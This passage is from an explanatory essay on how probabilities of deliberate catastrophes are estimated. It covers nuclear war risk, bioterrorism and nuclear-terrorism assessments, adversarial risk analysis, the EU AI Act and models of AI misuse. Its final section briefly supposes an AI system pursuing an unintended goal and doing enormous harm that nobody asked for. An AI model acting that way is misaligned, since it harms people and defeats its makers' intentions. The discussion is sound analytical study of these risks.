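Wlodek Rabinowicz examined this argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that people can predict their own choices while deliberating about them. Sam's bets are a bad measure of what he expects to do, as a prime minister's bets on war would be, but he may still have expectations.

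Levi also argued from rationality. If Kennedy had concluded that the blockade was best, and had been certain that he would do whatever was best, he would have been certain that he would not order the air strike. The strike would then no longer have been an option for him to compare with the blockade. But this argument applies only after he has reached a conclusion. Halfway through the week, a president can be 70% confident that the blockade will look best in the end, and he may also doubt that he will always do what he thinks best.

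Spohn's side can still say that the 70% would serve no purpose, because comparing two acts requires knowing what each would lead to, not how probable it is that one will choose either. Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, a 2016 paper, and self-prediction has uses outside the comparison. A president who thinks he will probably choose the blockade has a reason to have the navy prepare for one before he has decided.

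James Joyce, a philosopher who works on decision theory, replies that deliberating agents can have credences about their own acts, but that these need not match the earlier evidence, because believing that one will do something can help bring it about. If so, even if a historian had found Kennedy cautious in nine crises out of ten, Kennedy would not have to base his own credence on that record. His intention to order a blockade would justify his belief that he would order one. Anyone else would need a different justification, such as evidence that he usually carried out his intentions.

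The thesis applies only to one's own present choice. Kennedy's advisers could still predict what Kennedy would do, and Kennedy could still predict what Khrushchev would do. Years later, someone asked Sorensen whether Kennedy would have ordered air strikes if Khrushchev had not backed down. He said nobody could be certain, but he believed Kennedy would have searched for every possible peaceful solution.

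### A country forecasting its own conduct

A citizen who forecasts whether her country will use nuclear weapons is in Sorensen's position, because she is mostly predicting other people, though her own vote or protest might play a small part. The thesis extends to a society only when it decides as a single agent, and a cabinet considering a first strike is the closest case. The cabinet's members would learn little from a forecast of their own vote, but they could use forecasts of the consequences of each option.

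Societies face a related problem because forecasts can change what people do. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that overestimating a catastrophe may lead people to work harder at preventing it. Suppose that publishing a forecast of *r* prompts precautions that reduce the probability of war to 10% − *r*/2. A forecast of 10% would then be wrong because it would reduce the probability to 5%, while a forecast of 6⅔% would reduce it to 6⅔% and be accurate. Feedback therefore doesn't rule out an accurate public forecast, but the forecaster has to know how people will react.

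*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) avoids the problem by assuming that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. This assumption makes the estimates conditional on a policy, even when nobody states the condition.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

The simplest method counts years. If 2026 ends without a nuclear war, there will have been none in the 81 years since 1945. The observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that the risk is zero. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every annual rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *s* war years out of *n*, the probability that the next year will be a war year is

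(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With *s* = 0 and *n* = 81, the probability is 1/83, or about 1.2%. This is Carnap's formula with two kinds of year and λ = 2. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting point, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 and amounts to setting λ = 1. The same record then gives a probability of 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

If one of these rates were known to be correct and never changed, the probability of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 70% for Laplace's rate and 46% for Jeffreys's. But Laplace's rule itself gives a lower answer, because each further peaceful year reduces the estimate for the next one. The probability of a hundred more years of peace is

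82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182 = 82/182,

which leaves about 55% for war. The same correction reduces Jeffreys's 46% to about 33%.

The choice of years also matters. Including 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, raises Laplace's estimate to 2/84, or 2.4% a year. But only one country had the bomb then, so 1945 arguably belongs to a different reference class.

In a book chapter, Hellman compares the years of nuclear deterrence to tosses of a coin that has so far always landed tails, which makes it hard to estimate the probability of heads. The table shows how much we can infer from a peaceful record.

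| Constant annual risk | Probability of 81 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against 10% a year, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Hellman therefore argued against 0.1% in a different way. He reasoned that if the risk were that low, humanity should expect to survive about a thousand years of nuclear deterrence, including ten to twenty crises like the Cuban one, and he thought it imprudent to count on that. He concluded that the risk before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 was about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three.

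His claims about the Cuban missile crisis are not enough to support that conclusion. He argues that such a crisis happens about every sixty years and has more than a 10% probability of escalating to full-scale nuclear war. At exactly 10%, these crises would contribute only about 0.17% a year. To contribute 1% a year on their own, each would need a 60% probability of ending in nuclear war. Other routes to war could make up the difference, but the estimate would then depend on their probabilities too.

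The risk also probably varies from year to year. According to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the threats have changed along with geopolitics and the leaders, capabilities and aims of America's adversaries. Hellman accepts that the risk peaked in 1962, but defends assuming a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next crisis will come.

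This is reasonable for a long-run average, but it can hide differences between years that matter to someone in office. Imagine a century with 99 quiet years, each with a 0.1% risk of war, and one crisis year with a 40% risk. The probability of war over the century is about 46%, about the same as with a steady risk of 0.6% a year. But in the first case, nearly all the danger depends on how a few people behave in a single year. The years are also not independent, because one crisis can leave a dispute that causes the next, or it can lead to a safeguard like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

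### Breaking the path to war into steps

An event tree replaces the single annual rate with a series of steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Hellman used one in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He estimated that events capable of starting a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year, that a third of them lead to a major crisis, and that 10 to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a probability of nuclear use between 0.2% and 1% a year. If the further step to full-scale war also has a probability of 10 to 50%, the probability of full-scale war is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

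History offers some evidence for the first two steps, but the third is harder to estimate. Hellman based his estimate of it on what happened in 1962 and what the participants said about it, so his model still relies on judgments like Kennedy's and Bundy's. The tree shows where that judgment enters, and a critic can replace the 10 to 50% with another figure and see how the result changes.

Records of other close calls could help, but the political scientist Andrew Bennett warns that these records are biased and incomplete because governments keep some cases secret. He thinks careful case studies can help set a lower bound on the risk but can't give precise estimates.

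Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett drew a wider tree in 2018, with two main branches. On one, a government intends to start a nuclear war, either with a surprise attack or by escalating a conventional war. On the other, it attacks because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. They placed historical incidents on the tree but, as Beard and colleagues note, did not calculate an overall probability.

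The second branch still contains a deliberate act. If a warning system reports missiles that don't exist, a leader who orders retaliation acts for reasons that include a false belief. Suppose, as an invented example, that serious false alarms arrive at random, three a year on average, and that in quiet times each has a 1 in 10,000 probability of leading to a launch. The risk is then about 0.03% a year. If a crisis makes leaders a hundred times more likely to believe an alarm and launch, the risk rises to about 3% a year, even though the equipment fails no more often.

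Barrett, Baum and a colleague had earlier estimated the probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rowe and Beard report their 90% range as 0.001% to 7% a year, a 7,000-fold difference. They argue that such a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention to the danger rather than dismiss the estimate. That is fair, but the upper limit fits the past badly, because at a steady 7% a year the two countries would have had only about a 1% chance of avoiding such a war for sixty years.

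### Asking people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of specialists, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

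The experts' 5% is roughly 0.25% a year if spread evenly over about 21 years, and the superforecasters' 1% is roughly 0.05% a year. Laplace's rule gives about 20% for the same length of time, but it counts any nuclear war, including one that kills fewer than 10 million people.

The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Participants also said how other events would change their forecasts. The experts' median probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 was 25%, and their median estimate was that an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. If one person held both views and put the total risk at 5%, the risk given an invasion would be 10%, and futures where China invades would account for half of the total (0.25 × 10% = 2.5%). But the two medians can come from different people, so perhaps no one held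 both views. Beard and colleagues give the same warning about combining medians from a survey.

Williams and colleagues also asked how six policies would affect the risk. They told participants to count only what a policy would cause, not what its adoption would reveal about the world. An arms treaty might reduce the number of weapons, but it would also be a sign that relations had already improved, and only the first effect is a reason to sign one. The median expert thought that a secure network for leaders to communicate in a crisis would cut the risk by a quarter, and that all six policies together would halve it. The experts gave the network only a 15% chance of being adopted, rising to 25% if someone spent $500 million promoting it. They could forecast their own societies' conduct while trying to change it.

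Nobody will be able to score the main question for years, so the researchers rated participants partly on how well they predicted the median expert's answer. Earlier work had found that this can produce forecasts as accurate as those produced by rewarding people for accuracy itself. But someone can predict experts' answers about nuclear war very well without knowing whether the experts are right. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most tests of forecasting skill look only a few months ahead, and that earlier forecasts of catastrophes differed by orders of magnitude.

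The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how, in March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that someone would die from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 1 in 5,000 and the lowest was 1 in 20 billion. At the lowest estimate, a month like that one would have to repeat for more than a billion years before such a death became likely. That estimate is meaningful as a degree of belief, but no record of human governments could justify it.

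Estimates for the wider war also varied. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave a 0.35% probability that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, and listed an accident or a false alarm as the most likely cause of escalation. Hellman compared each year of the war to a round of Russian roulette, which implies about 17% a year. Three years of war without a nuclear exchange would have a probability of 58% at Hellman's rate and 99% at a rate of 0.35% a year. That slightly favours the lower estimate but is far from settling the matter.

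### What the methods can support

Hellman had called for scientific bodies to study how likely deterrence was to fail, and Congress later commissioned a study from the National Academies. The National Academies describe risk assessment as "complex and often controversial", and they use unclassified information to examine its methods and history in this field. The public has only an abbreviated version of the study's second phase, so outsiders have to judge some of these risks without all the evidence governments hold.

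Beard and colleagues reviewed more than sixty published estimates of existential hazards and found that 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They also informally rated each estimation method, and the table gives their ratings for the methods most similar to those used for nuclear war.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
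|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged expert surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Beard and colleagues class Hellman's chain of steps as a simple model. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster through every combination of failures that could produce it. In structured elicitation, experts give estimates with reasons, see a summary of what others said, and revise. Beard and colleagues want researchers to use this method more, so they object only to careless opinions. The 2024 study partly answers that objection, since the researchers checked participants' expertise and collected their reasons. But its two surveys covered different subjects, and the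 second did not let participants revise their answers to the first.

Defenders of the numbers also point to their uses. Hellman thinks that without a quantitative argument, opponents can dismiss concern about nuclear war as mere opinion. Williams and colleagues argue that numbers make people examine their assumptions and help officials compare dangers, though they concede that readers may mistake a precise figure for a certain one. Rowe and Beard add that setting priorities may require only a ranking of risks. They cite an estimate of 1 in 10 million a year for an asteroid impact big enough to cause extinction. The superforecasters' figure for a nuclear catastrophe is about 5,000 times higher, so it could be much too high and a nuclear catastrophe would still be more likely than such an impact, though much less severe.

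### Faults, alarms and orders

False alarms are the part of the risk that most resembles a chance process. Chips fail and radars misidentify rockets for many separate reasons, whether or not anyone has forecast it. An engineer can count alarms as Bunge's telephone engineer counts calls, and can test whether they arrive at random. The officers who check the alarms are harder to model. Drills show how often they follow procedure, but officers may know that a drill is not a real attack, so they may act differently in an actual alarm.

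A decision does not become a chance process just because other people are unaware of it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers attacked three Soviet submarines without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. Hellman reports that, according to some of the crew, one captain ordered his torpedo armed. Kennedy could not see or control this danger, but it was still a choice for the captain.

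Leaders can also choose how much to leave to chance. The economist Thomas Schelling described threats in which a government deliberately enters a situation it might lose control of. The blockade was partly such a threat, since it put armed ships close together and relied on their crews to avoid a fight. Kennedy decided to run that risk, but accidents and other people's decisions would determine whether it led to war.

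An order to launch a first strike is the least like a chance event. No nuclear power has launched one against another, so there are no past cases to count, and each leader is trying to anticipate the other. The most useful probabilities here are conditional on a policy. For example, Kennedy could use the probability that Khrushchev would fight if the United States bombed Cuba to decide whether to bomb. The probability that Kennedy would order the bombing was more useful to people who had to prepare for it, including Khrushchev.

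## Bioterrorism and attackers who react to defences

In 2004, President George W. Bush directed the US Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. The department completed its first assessment in January 2006, according to the National Academies. Its analysts had to assign probabilities to terrorists' choices, including which disease or poison to use and where to release it. Leaders in a nuclear crisis also react to each other, but a terrorist group usually has many possible targets and can study a government's defences before picking one. In 2008, a National Research Council committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

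### How the 2006 assessment worked

The department took its method from studies of nuclear reactor safety, in which engineers estimate how likely one part after another is to fail. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the committee's report, sets out the resulting event tree, which had 17 stages, far more than Hellman's tree for nuclear war. The first three covered how often a group would try to attack, which of eight types of target it would choose, and which of 28 biological agents it would use. Later stages covered how the group would obtain, prepare and release the agent, whether the authorities would stop it, and whether anyone would detect the attack.

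Experts estimated a probability for every branch, including the terrorists' choices and the police's successes. Most of the experts came from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio. If they gave a group a 10% probability of choosing a certain type of target, and a 5% probability of choosing a certain agent for that target, the probability of both choices was 0.5%. The remaining stages made the probability much smaller. Even assuming a particular agent had been chosen, a typical complete scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, and might kill tens of thousands of people.

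Software multiplied each scenario's probability by the deaths it would cause and summed the results for each agent. The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths, which officials could use to judge where the country's defences had gaps.

### The committee's objections

The committee's main objection was that the department had treated terrorists' decisions like equipment failures. It wrote that the probability of an adversary's choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Suppose scientists discover that one agent is far deadlier than anyone had thought. In the 2006 model, the expected deaths from an attack with that agent would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay at the experts' estimate. That probability would also stay the same if the government bought a vaccine that made the agent nearly useless.

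The National Academies committee considered whether the department needed another way of handling uncertainty and concluded that probability theory was suited to the task. Unlike Bunge, it accepted that a terrorist's choice could have a probability, but it doubted that experts could supply a reliable one without first analysing the choice from the terrorist's point of view.

The committee wanted models of terrorists who watch American defences and try to achieve as much as they can. In one of its proposals, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks a response, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. An analyst using such a model can work out how much harm terrorists could cause by choosing well, without having to predict what they will do. Her estimate will be too high if they choose badly.

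The committee also found plain mistakes. One concerned groups that attack repeatedly until someone stops them. If a group has succeeded once, and each further attack has a probability λ of getting past the authorities, the expected number of successful attacks is

1 / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.9, that is 10. The department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, the department's contractors offered a replacement, which gave 91. The committee doubted that even the right formula would be much use, because the United States would change its defences after a first attack, as it did after 11 September 2001, and all the other probabilities would change too.

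The department also scaled its results so that the risks of all the agents added up to 1, and it did not publish the scaling factor. In the committee's hypothetical example, new detectors and quarantine rules cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level, but the published figures stayed the same. Officials could see which agent ranked highest but not whether the danger was large enough to justify the cost of reducing it.

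The experts had also given ranges for their probabilities, and the software drew 500 sets of numbers from those ranges. The committee showed that the averages were enough to calculate the overall risk. Readers can still learn from a range that an expert knows very little, but the department did not use that information in its rankings.

The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt every recommendation it found credible and practicable, but it did not accept the main one. Its technical reply, Department of Homeland Security (2008), came with a letter disputing that recommendation and a poll of risk analysts conducted by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. The assessment also remained in use. Years later GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the department's biodefence laboratory still chose its research mainly from knowledge gaps identified in the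 assessments.

### Are terrorists like earthquakes?

Ezell and von Winterfeldt went on to defend the use of such probabilities with three co-authors. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, recommended the formula

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

They claimed only that the expected loss is a "useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, whether the event is an earthquake, a pump failure or a terrorist attack. That is correct if probabilities are credences.

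Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that such a credence often does not help anyone choose a defence. They first imagined a terrorist who reads a government analysis in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The terrorist avoids the top two, because the government may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult, and so carries out the third. A forecaster of war can sometimes publish an accurate figure by allowing for people's reactions to it, but no published ranking can be accurate here, because the terrorist will always choose the attack ranked third. A different terrorist might attempt the attack that the experts think most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would come true.

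The department's results were classified, but Brown and Cox had a second argument that applies even when an analysis stays secret. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two ports. Both sides know that an attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and 60% at port B, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can spend her whole budget on one port, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or divide it between the two, which cuts the deaths at either port to 200,000.

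An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should protect B. But he may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. If it would, he attacks B and succeeds. If not, he turns to A, where he has a 30% chance. Protecting B then leaves

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

expected deaths. The table compares the two defences, and its last row is for an attacker who can investigate both ports and prefers A if both attacks would work.

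| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths if the defender protects B | Expected deaths if she divides the money |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender has no idea which row she is in, Brown and Cox recommend a robust choice, meaning the one whose worst result is least bad. That choice is to divide the money, because the worst she can then expect is 144,000 deaths rather than 342,000.

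The example is a good reason to think about what attackers can learn, but a weaker reason to stop assigning probabilities to their choices. Brown and Cox's calculation for the second row needed the probability that the attacker goes to B, which is 60%. They got it by working through his decision, as the National Research Council had recommended, and they say that such modelling is possible. A defender could go further and assign a credence to each row. If she had ruled out the last row, dividing the money would be better only if she thought the second row more than about five-eighths likely.

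Brown and Cox also suggest that well-informed attackers can be less of a threat, since they abandon attacks that would fail. Their numbers don't support this if the threat is measured in deaths. An attacker who can investigate both ports strikes only 72% of the time but always succeeds, so with no defences he would kill 720,000 people on average. An attacker with no extra information always strikes and would kill 600,000 on average.

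Records of earlier attacks can also mislead. In another invented example, a group has used two types of attack and sent both elite and ordinary members to carry them out.

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

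Both elite and ordinary members succeed more often with type B, but the group has used its best people for type A. A defender who has only the first row will therefore conclude that she is much more vulnerable to type A. If she strengthens her defences against it, the group can move its best people to type B and succeed more often than before. This makes the reference-class problem harder, because the attacker knows which classes matter and the defender doesn't.

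Brown and Cox were less convincing about experts in general. They cited Tetlock's early work to claim that experts predict the acts of political leaders slightly less accurately than random guessing. The superforecasters and the Canadian intelligence analysts did far better. But the people whose decisions they forecast were not studying the forecasts to defeat them, so those results only modestly support assigning probabilities to terrorists' choices.

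### Two targets and one guard

A smaller example shows what goes wrong when an analyst treats the odds of attack as fixed. A successful attack would cause a loss of 100 at target A or 60 at target B. The defender has one guard, who stops any attack on the target he is guarding.

| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 60 |
| Guard at B | 100 | 0 |

Suppose experts give an 80% probability to an attack on A and 20% to an attack on B. A guard at A leaves an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12, and a guard at B leaves 0.8 × 100 = 80. The defender therefore guards A and reports an expected loss of 12. But if the attacker can see the guard, he attacks B instead, and the loss is 60.

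A is still the right place for a visible guard, because moving him to B would expose A to a loss of 100. So the experts' odds led the defender to choose the right post but badly underestimate the remaining danger. If a second guard cost 30, she would turn him down because she put the remaining expected loss at only 12, although he would save her 60.

She can do better if she can hide the guard and choose his post at random. Let *g* be the probability that he is at A. An attack on A then costs 100(1 − *g*) on average, and an attack on B costs 60*g*. If one of these is larger, a clever attacker will choose that target, so the defender does best to make them equal:

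100(1 − *g*) = 60*g*, which gives *g* = 62.5%.

Her expected loss is then 37.5 whichever target he attacks. The attacker has a similar problem, because a defender who could guess his target would put the guard there. If he attacks A with probability *a*, her expected loss is 60(1 − *a*) when she guards A and 100*a* when she guards B. These are equal when *a* is 37.5%. He attacks A, the more valuable target, less often than B because the guard is more likely to be at A. Experts who looked only at the value of the targets could easily have thought A the more likely target.

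### Attackers who choose at random

Game theorists call a plan of this kind a mixed strategy because the player chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. An attacker could carry out his plan by drawing a ball from a bag of three red balls and five black ones, and attacking A if the ball is red. The attack on A would have an objective probability of 37.5%. Bunge counted random sampling as a chance process, so he should have accepted this number, although the decision to use the bag would still be deliberate.

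There is little evidence that many attackers choose their targets at random. An attacker who picks a target for ordinary reasons, such as a grudge or a relative who works there, is not choosing at random. Defenders sometimes do randomise, as Los Angeles International Airport did in 2007 when it began using software to vary its checkpoints and dog patrols unpredictably.

But the defender doesn't need the attacker to randomise. If she guards A 62.5% of the time and he cannot see the guard, her expected loss is 37.5 whether he always attacks A, always attacks B or switches between them in some pattern. She can therefore choose a sensible defence without assigning a probability to his choice. Someone who agrees with Bunge that his choice has no probability could still use this method, because only her choice of which target to guard is random.

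But this kind of safety can lead to avoidable losses, because the game's solution isn't based on anything the defender knows about the particular attacker. If she had good reason to believe that the attacker cared only about A, perhaps because it was a famous building, she could guard A every day and expect to lose nothing.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009, David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a middle course called adversarial risk analysis. The defender models the attacker's decision as he might see it. She is unsure what he wants and knows, so she assigns credences to the possibilities. For each possible attacker, she works out how he would respond to each defence, then adds up her credences in all the attackers who would choose the same target.

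Suppose the attacker in the earlier two-target example can see the guard. The defender is 70% confident that he wants to do as much damage as possible, and 30% confident that he will attack A whatever she does.

| Defence | Probability of an attack on A | Probability of an attack on B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 30% | 70% | 42 |
| Guard at B | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The analysis now produces the probabilities of attack, and they change with the defence. They are policy-conditional probabilities, like the ones Kennedy needed for the air strike and the blockade. The figure of 42 is also a better guide than the 12 to whether a second guard is worth hiring.

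Somebody still has to justify the 70% and the 30%, which are inputs. Intelligence about a group's aims might justify them better than it could justify a direct guess at the group's next target, because aims usually change more slowly than plans. A careful attacker will also consider what the defender believes about him, so she may need credences about his beliefs about her beliefs, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Analysts usually stop after a step or two, and how much that matters depends on how carefully the attacker thinks.

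### Two forecasts that have come due

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, calculated a 29% probability that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb somewhere within ten years. He offered this as a numerical example and invited readers to substitute their own figures. He assumed that two groups were capable of such an attack, and that each had a 30% probability in any year of seriously trying to get a weapon or the material for one. His model included four ways they could try to get either.

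| Route | Share of attempts | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% |

Taken together, these give an attempt a 20% chance of success. Bunn then allowed a 40% chance that the group could make a working bomb and a 70% chance that it could deliver and detonate it. So each attempt had a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6% of ending in a nuclear explosion. With six attempts expected in ten years, the probability of at least one explosion is

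1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ = 29%.

Bunn had evidence for some of his inputs. He counted three to six known attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material in the previous fifteen years, which suggested a yearly rate of 10 to 20% for each group. He raised this to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. At 10 to 20%, with everything else unchanged, the ten-year probability would have been 11 to 21%.

Because Bunn printed every step, readers can also catch his mistakes. He calculated that a policy that removed a fifth of the groups and reduced the others' chances of success by 40% would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But he applied the 40% reduction to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% risk from each attempt. With the right figure, the policy cuts the ten-year risk to about 15%, roughly half the original.

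The ten years passed without a nuclear terrorist attack, but this is only weak evidence against the 29% estimate, since there was a 71% chance of no attack if the estimate was right. Other forecasts that Bunn mentioned ranged from 1% to 50%. Someone who in 2006 thought 29% and 1% were equally likely to be correct should have lowered their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 42% by 2016. Even twenty years without an attack would have had a probability of about 50% at Bunn's yearly rate.

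The quiet decade was stronger evidence against the most alarming claims. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog by specialists in the field, criticised a suggestion that the risk was 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of ten quiet years would have been only 11%. The blog's own estimate was about ten times lower, which would make ten quiet years 82% likely.

Bunn's recommendations did not depend much on the exact probability. He put the cost of a nuclear attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% risk over ten years meant an expected loss of $40 billion. That would justify substantial spending on guards and fences at sites that hold bomb material.

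The second forecast came from a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In December 2008 it warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that in more than 100 pages the commission never explained how it reached this conclusion, except to say that it had talked to many experts. Readers therefore could not check the forecast step by step, as they could with Bunn's.

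They also could not be sure what would count as an attack. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, criticised the prediction, saying it depended on a government estimate in which an attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one person or a few. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Barack Obama and a senator. Nobody died. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether the commission would have counted those letters as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction or meant only something that could kill thousands.

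Many reports of the forecast also left out a condition. The WMD Commission's *The Clock Is Ticking* quotes the forecast as beginning "Unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The WMD Commission (2010) repeated that wording and called the assessment unanimous. The commission's probability therefore applied only if governments failed to act decisively. If they did act decisively, the lack of an attack by the end of 2013 is no evidence against the forecast. The wording doesn't specify how much action would have been enough.

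If we ignore the condition, count only large attacks and take "more likely than not" to mean 60%, the commission's forecast still left a 40% chance of no attack. Someone who began by thinking 60% and 10% equally likely to be the right figure should have lowered their confidence in 60% from 50% to 31% when no such attack happened. That is a reason to trust the forecast less, but the commission's failure to give any reasoning for it is a stronger one.

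### Malicious risks in official documents

The British government uses a separate method for deliberate harm in its National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the country might face. For floods and accidents, officials can draw on historical data and models. For malicious risks such as terrorist attacks, they consider the attackers' intentions and capabilities and how vulnerable the targets are. They assess malicious risks over the next two years and other risks over the next five, which makes sense because attackers' intentions can change faster than the conditions that cause floods. The register shows both kinds of risk on one chart, so readers can easily compare their likelihoods without noticing that officials estimated them differently.

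The European Union's AI Act has no separate method for deliberate harm. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and imposes stricter rules on AI systems that pose greater risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines give a method for calculating risk. The word "combination" is particularly unclear. If it means multiplication, a 1% chance of harming 10,000 people is as bad as a certainty of harming 100. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first.

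They also warn of "risk hacking". The Act lets a company avoid the stricter rules for a system on the list of sensitive uses by declaring that it poses no significant risk. A company that also chooses how to calculate the risk has an obvious reason to pick a method that gives a low estimate. This problem differs from terrorists' reactions, but it also arises because people act on the estimate.

### Estimating the misuse of AI

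Researchers have started to build models like Bunn's of how people misuse AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in late 2025. The models estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They do not cover AI systems that act against their makers' wishes.

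Invented figures show how such a calculation works. Suppose 50 groups each make two attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs 10 million dollars. The expected loss is

50 × 2 × 0.01 × 10 million = 10 million dollars a year.

If an AI system doubles the success rate, the expected loss doubles to 20 million. But if the better odds also attract 25 more groups, the expected loss rises to 30 million. An analyst who holds the number of attackers fixed will miss the second effect, just as the 2006 bioterrorism model left out terrorists' reactions to a deadlier agent. Conversely, better defences can discourage people from trying.

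The probability of success is the easiest of these inputs to measure. Hong and colleagues measured it for biology in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to do laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus, and let about half use language models. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Four of the 77 novices with access to the models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. There is no sign in these results that the models made novices much more dangerous, but with so few successes we cannot rule out a large relative effect. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with anything from the models lowering the success rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by 6, which would nearly double it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared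 since.

Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do in a laboratory, not how many people would want to make a virus as a weapon or how long they would keep trying. Researchers can repeat the trial with newer models and more participants, but they can't recruit a random sample of would-be attackers, so estimates of how many there are and how often they will try have to come from intelligence, past cases and judgment.

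## AI catastrophe estimates built from chains of premises

In most scenarios for an AI catastrophe, nobody wants the catastrophe to happen. A company might release a powerful system in the belief that it is safe, and the system might then do enormous damage in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant it to have. But people still have to decide to build the system, release it and leave it running, and governments have to decide whether to step in. The harm can come about in several ways:

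- Someone may intend it, for example by using an AI system to help make a weapon.
- People may cause it unintentionally through a deliberate choice, as when a company skips safety tests because a rival is about to release a product.
- An AI system may do something harmful that nobody asked for.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw similar distinctions. They argue that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, and they decline to estimate a probability.

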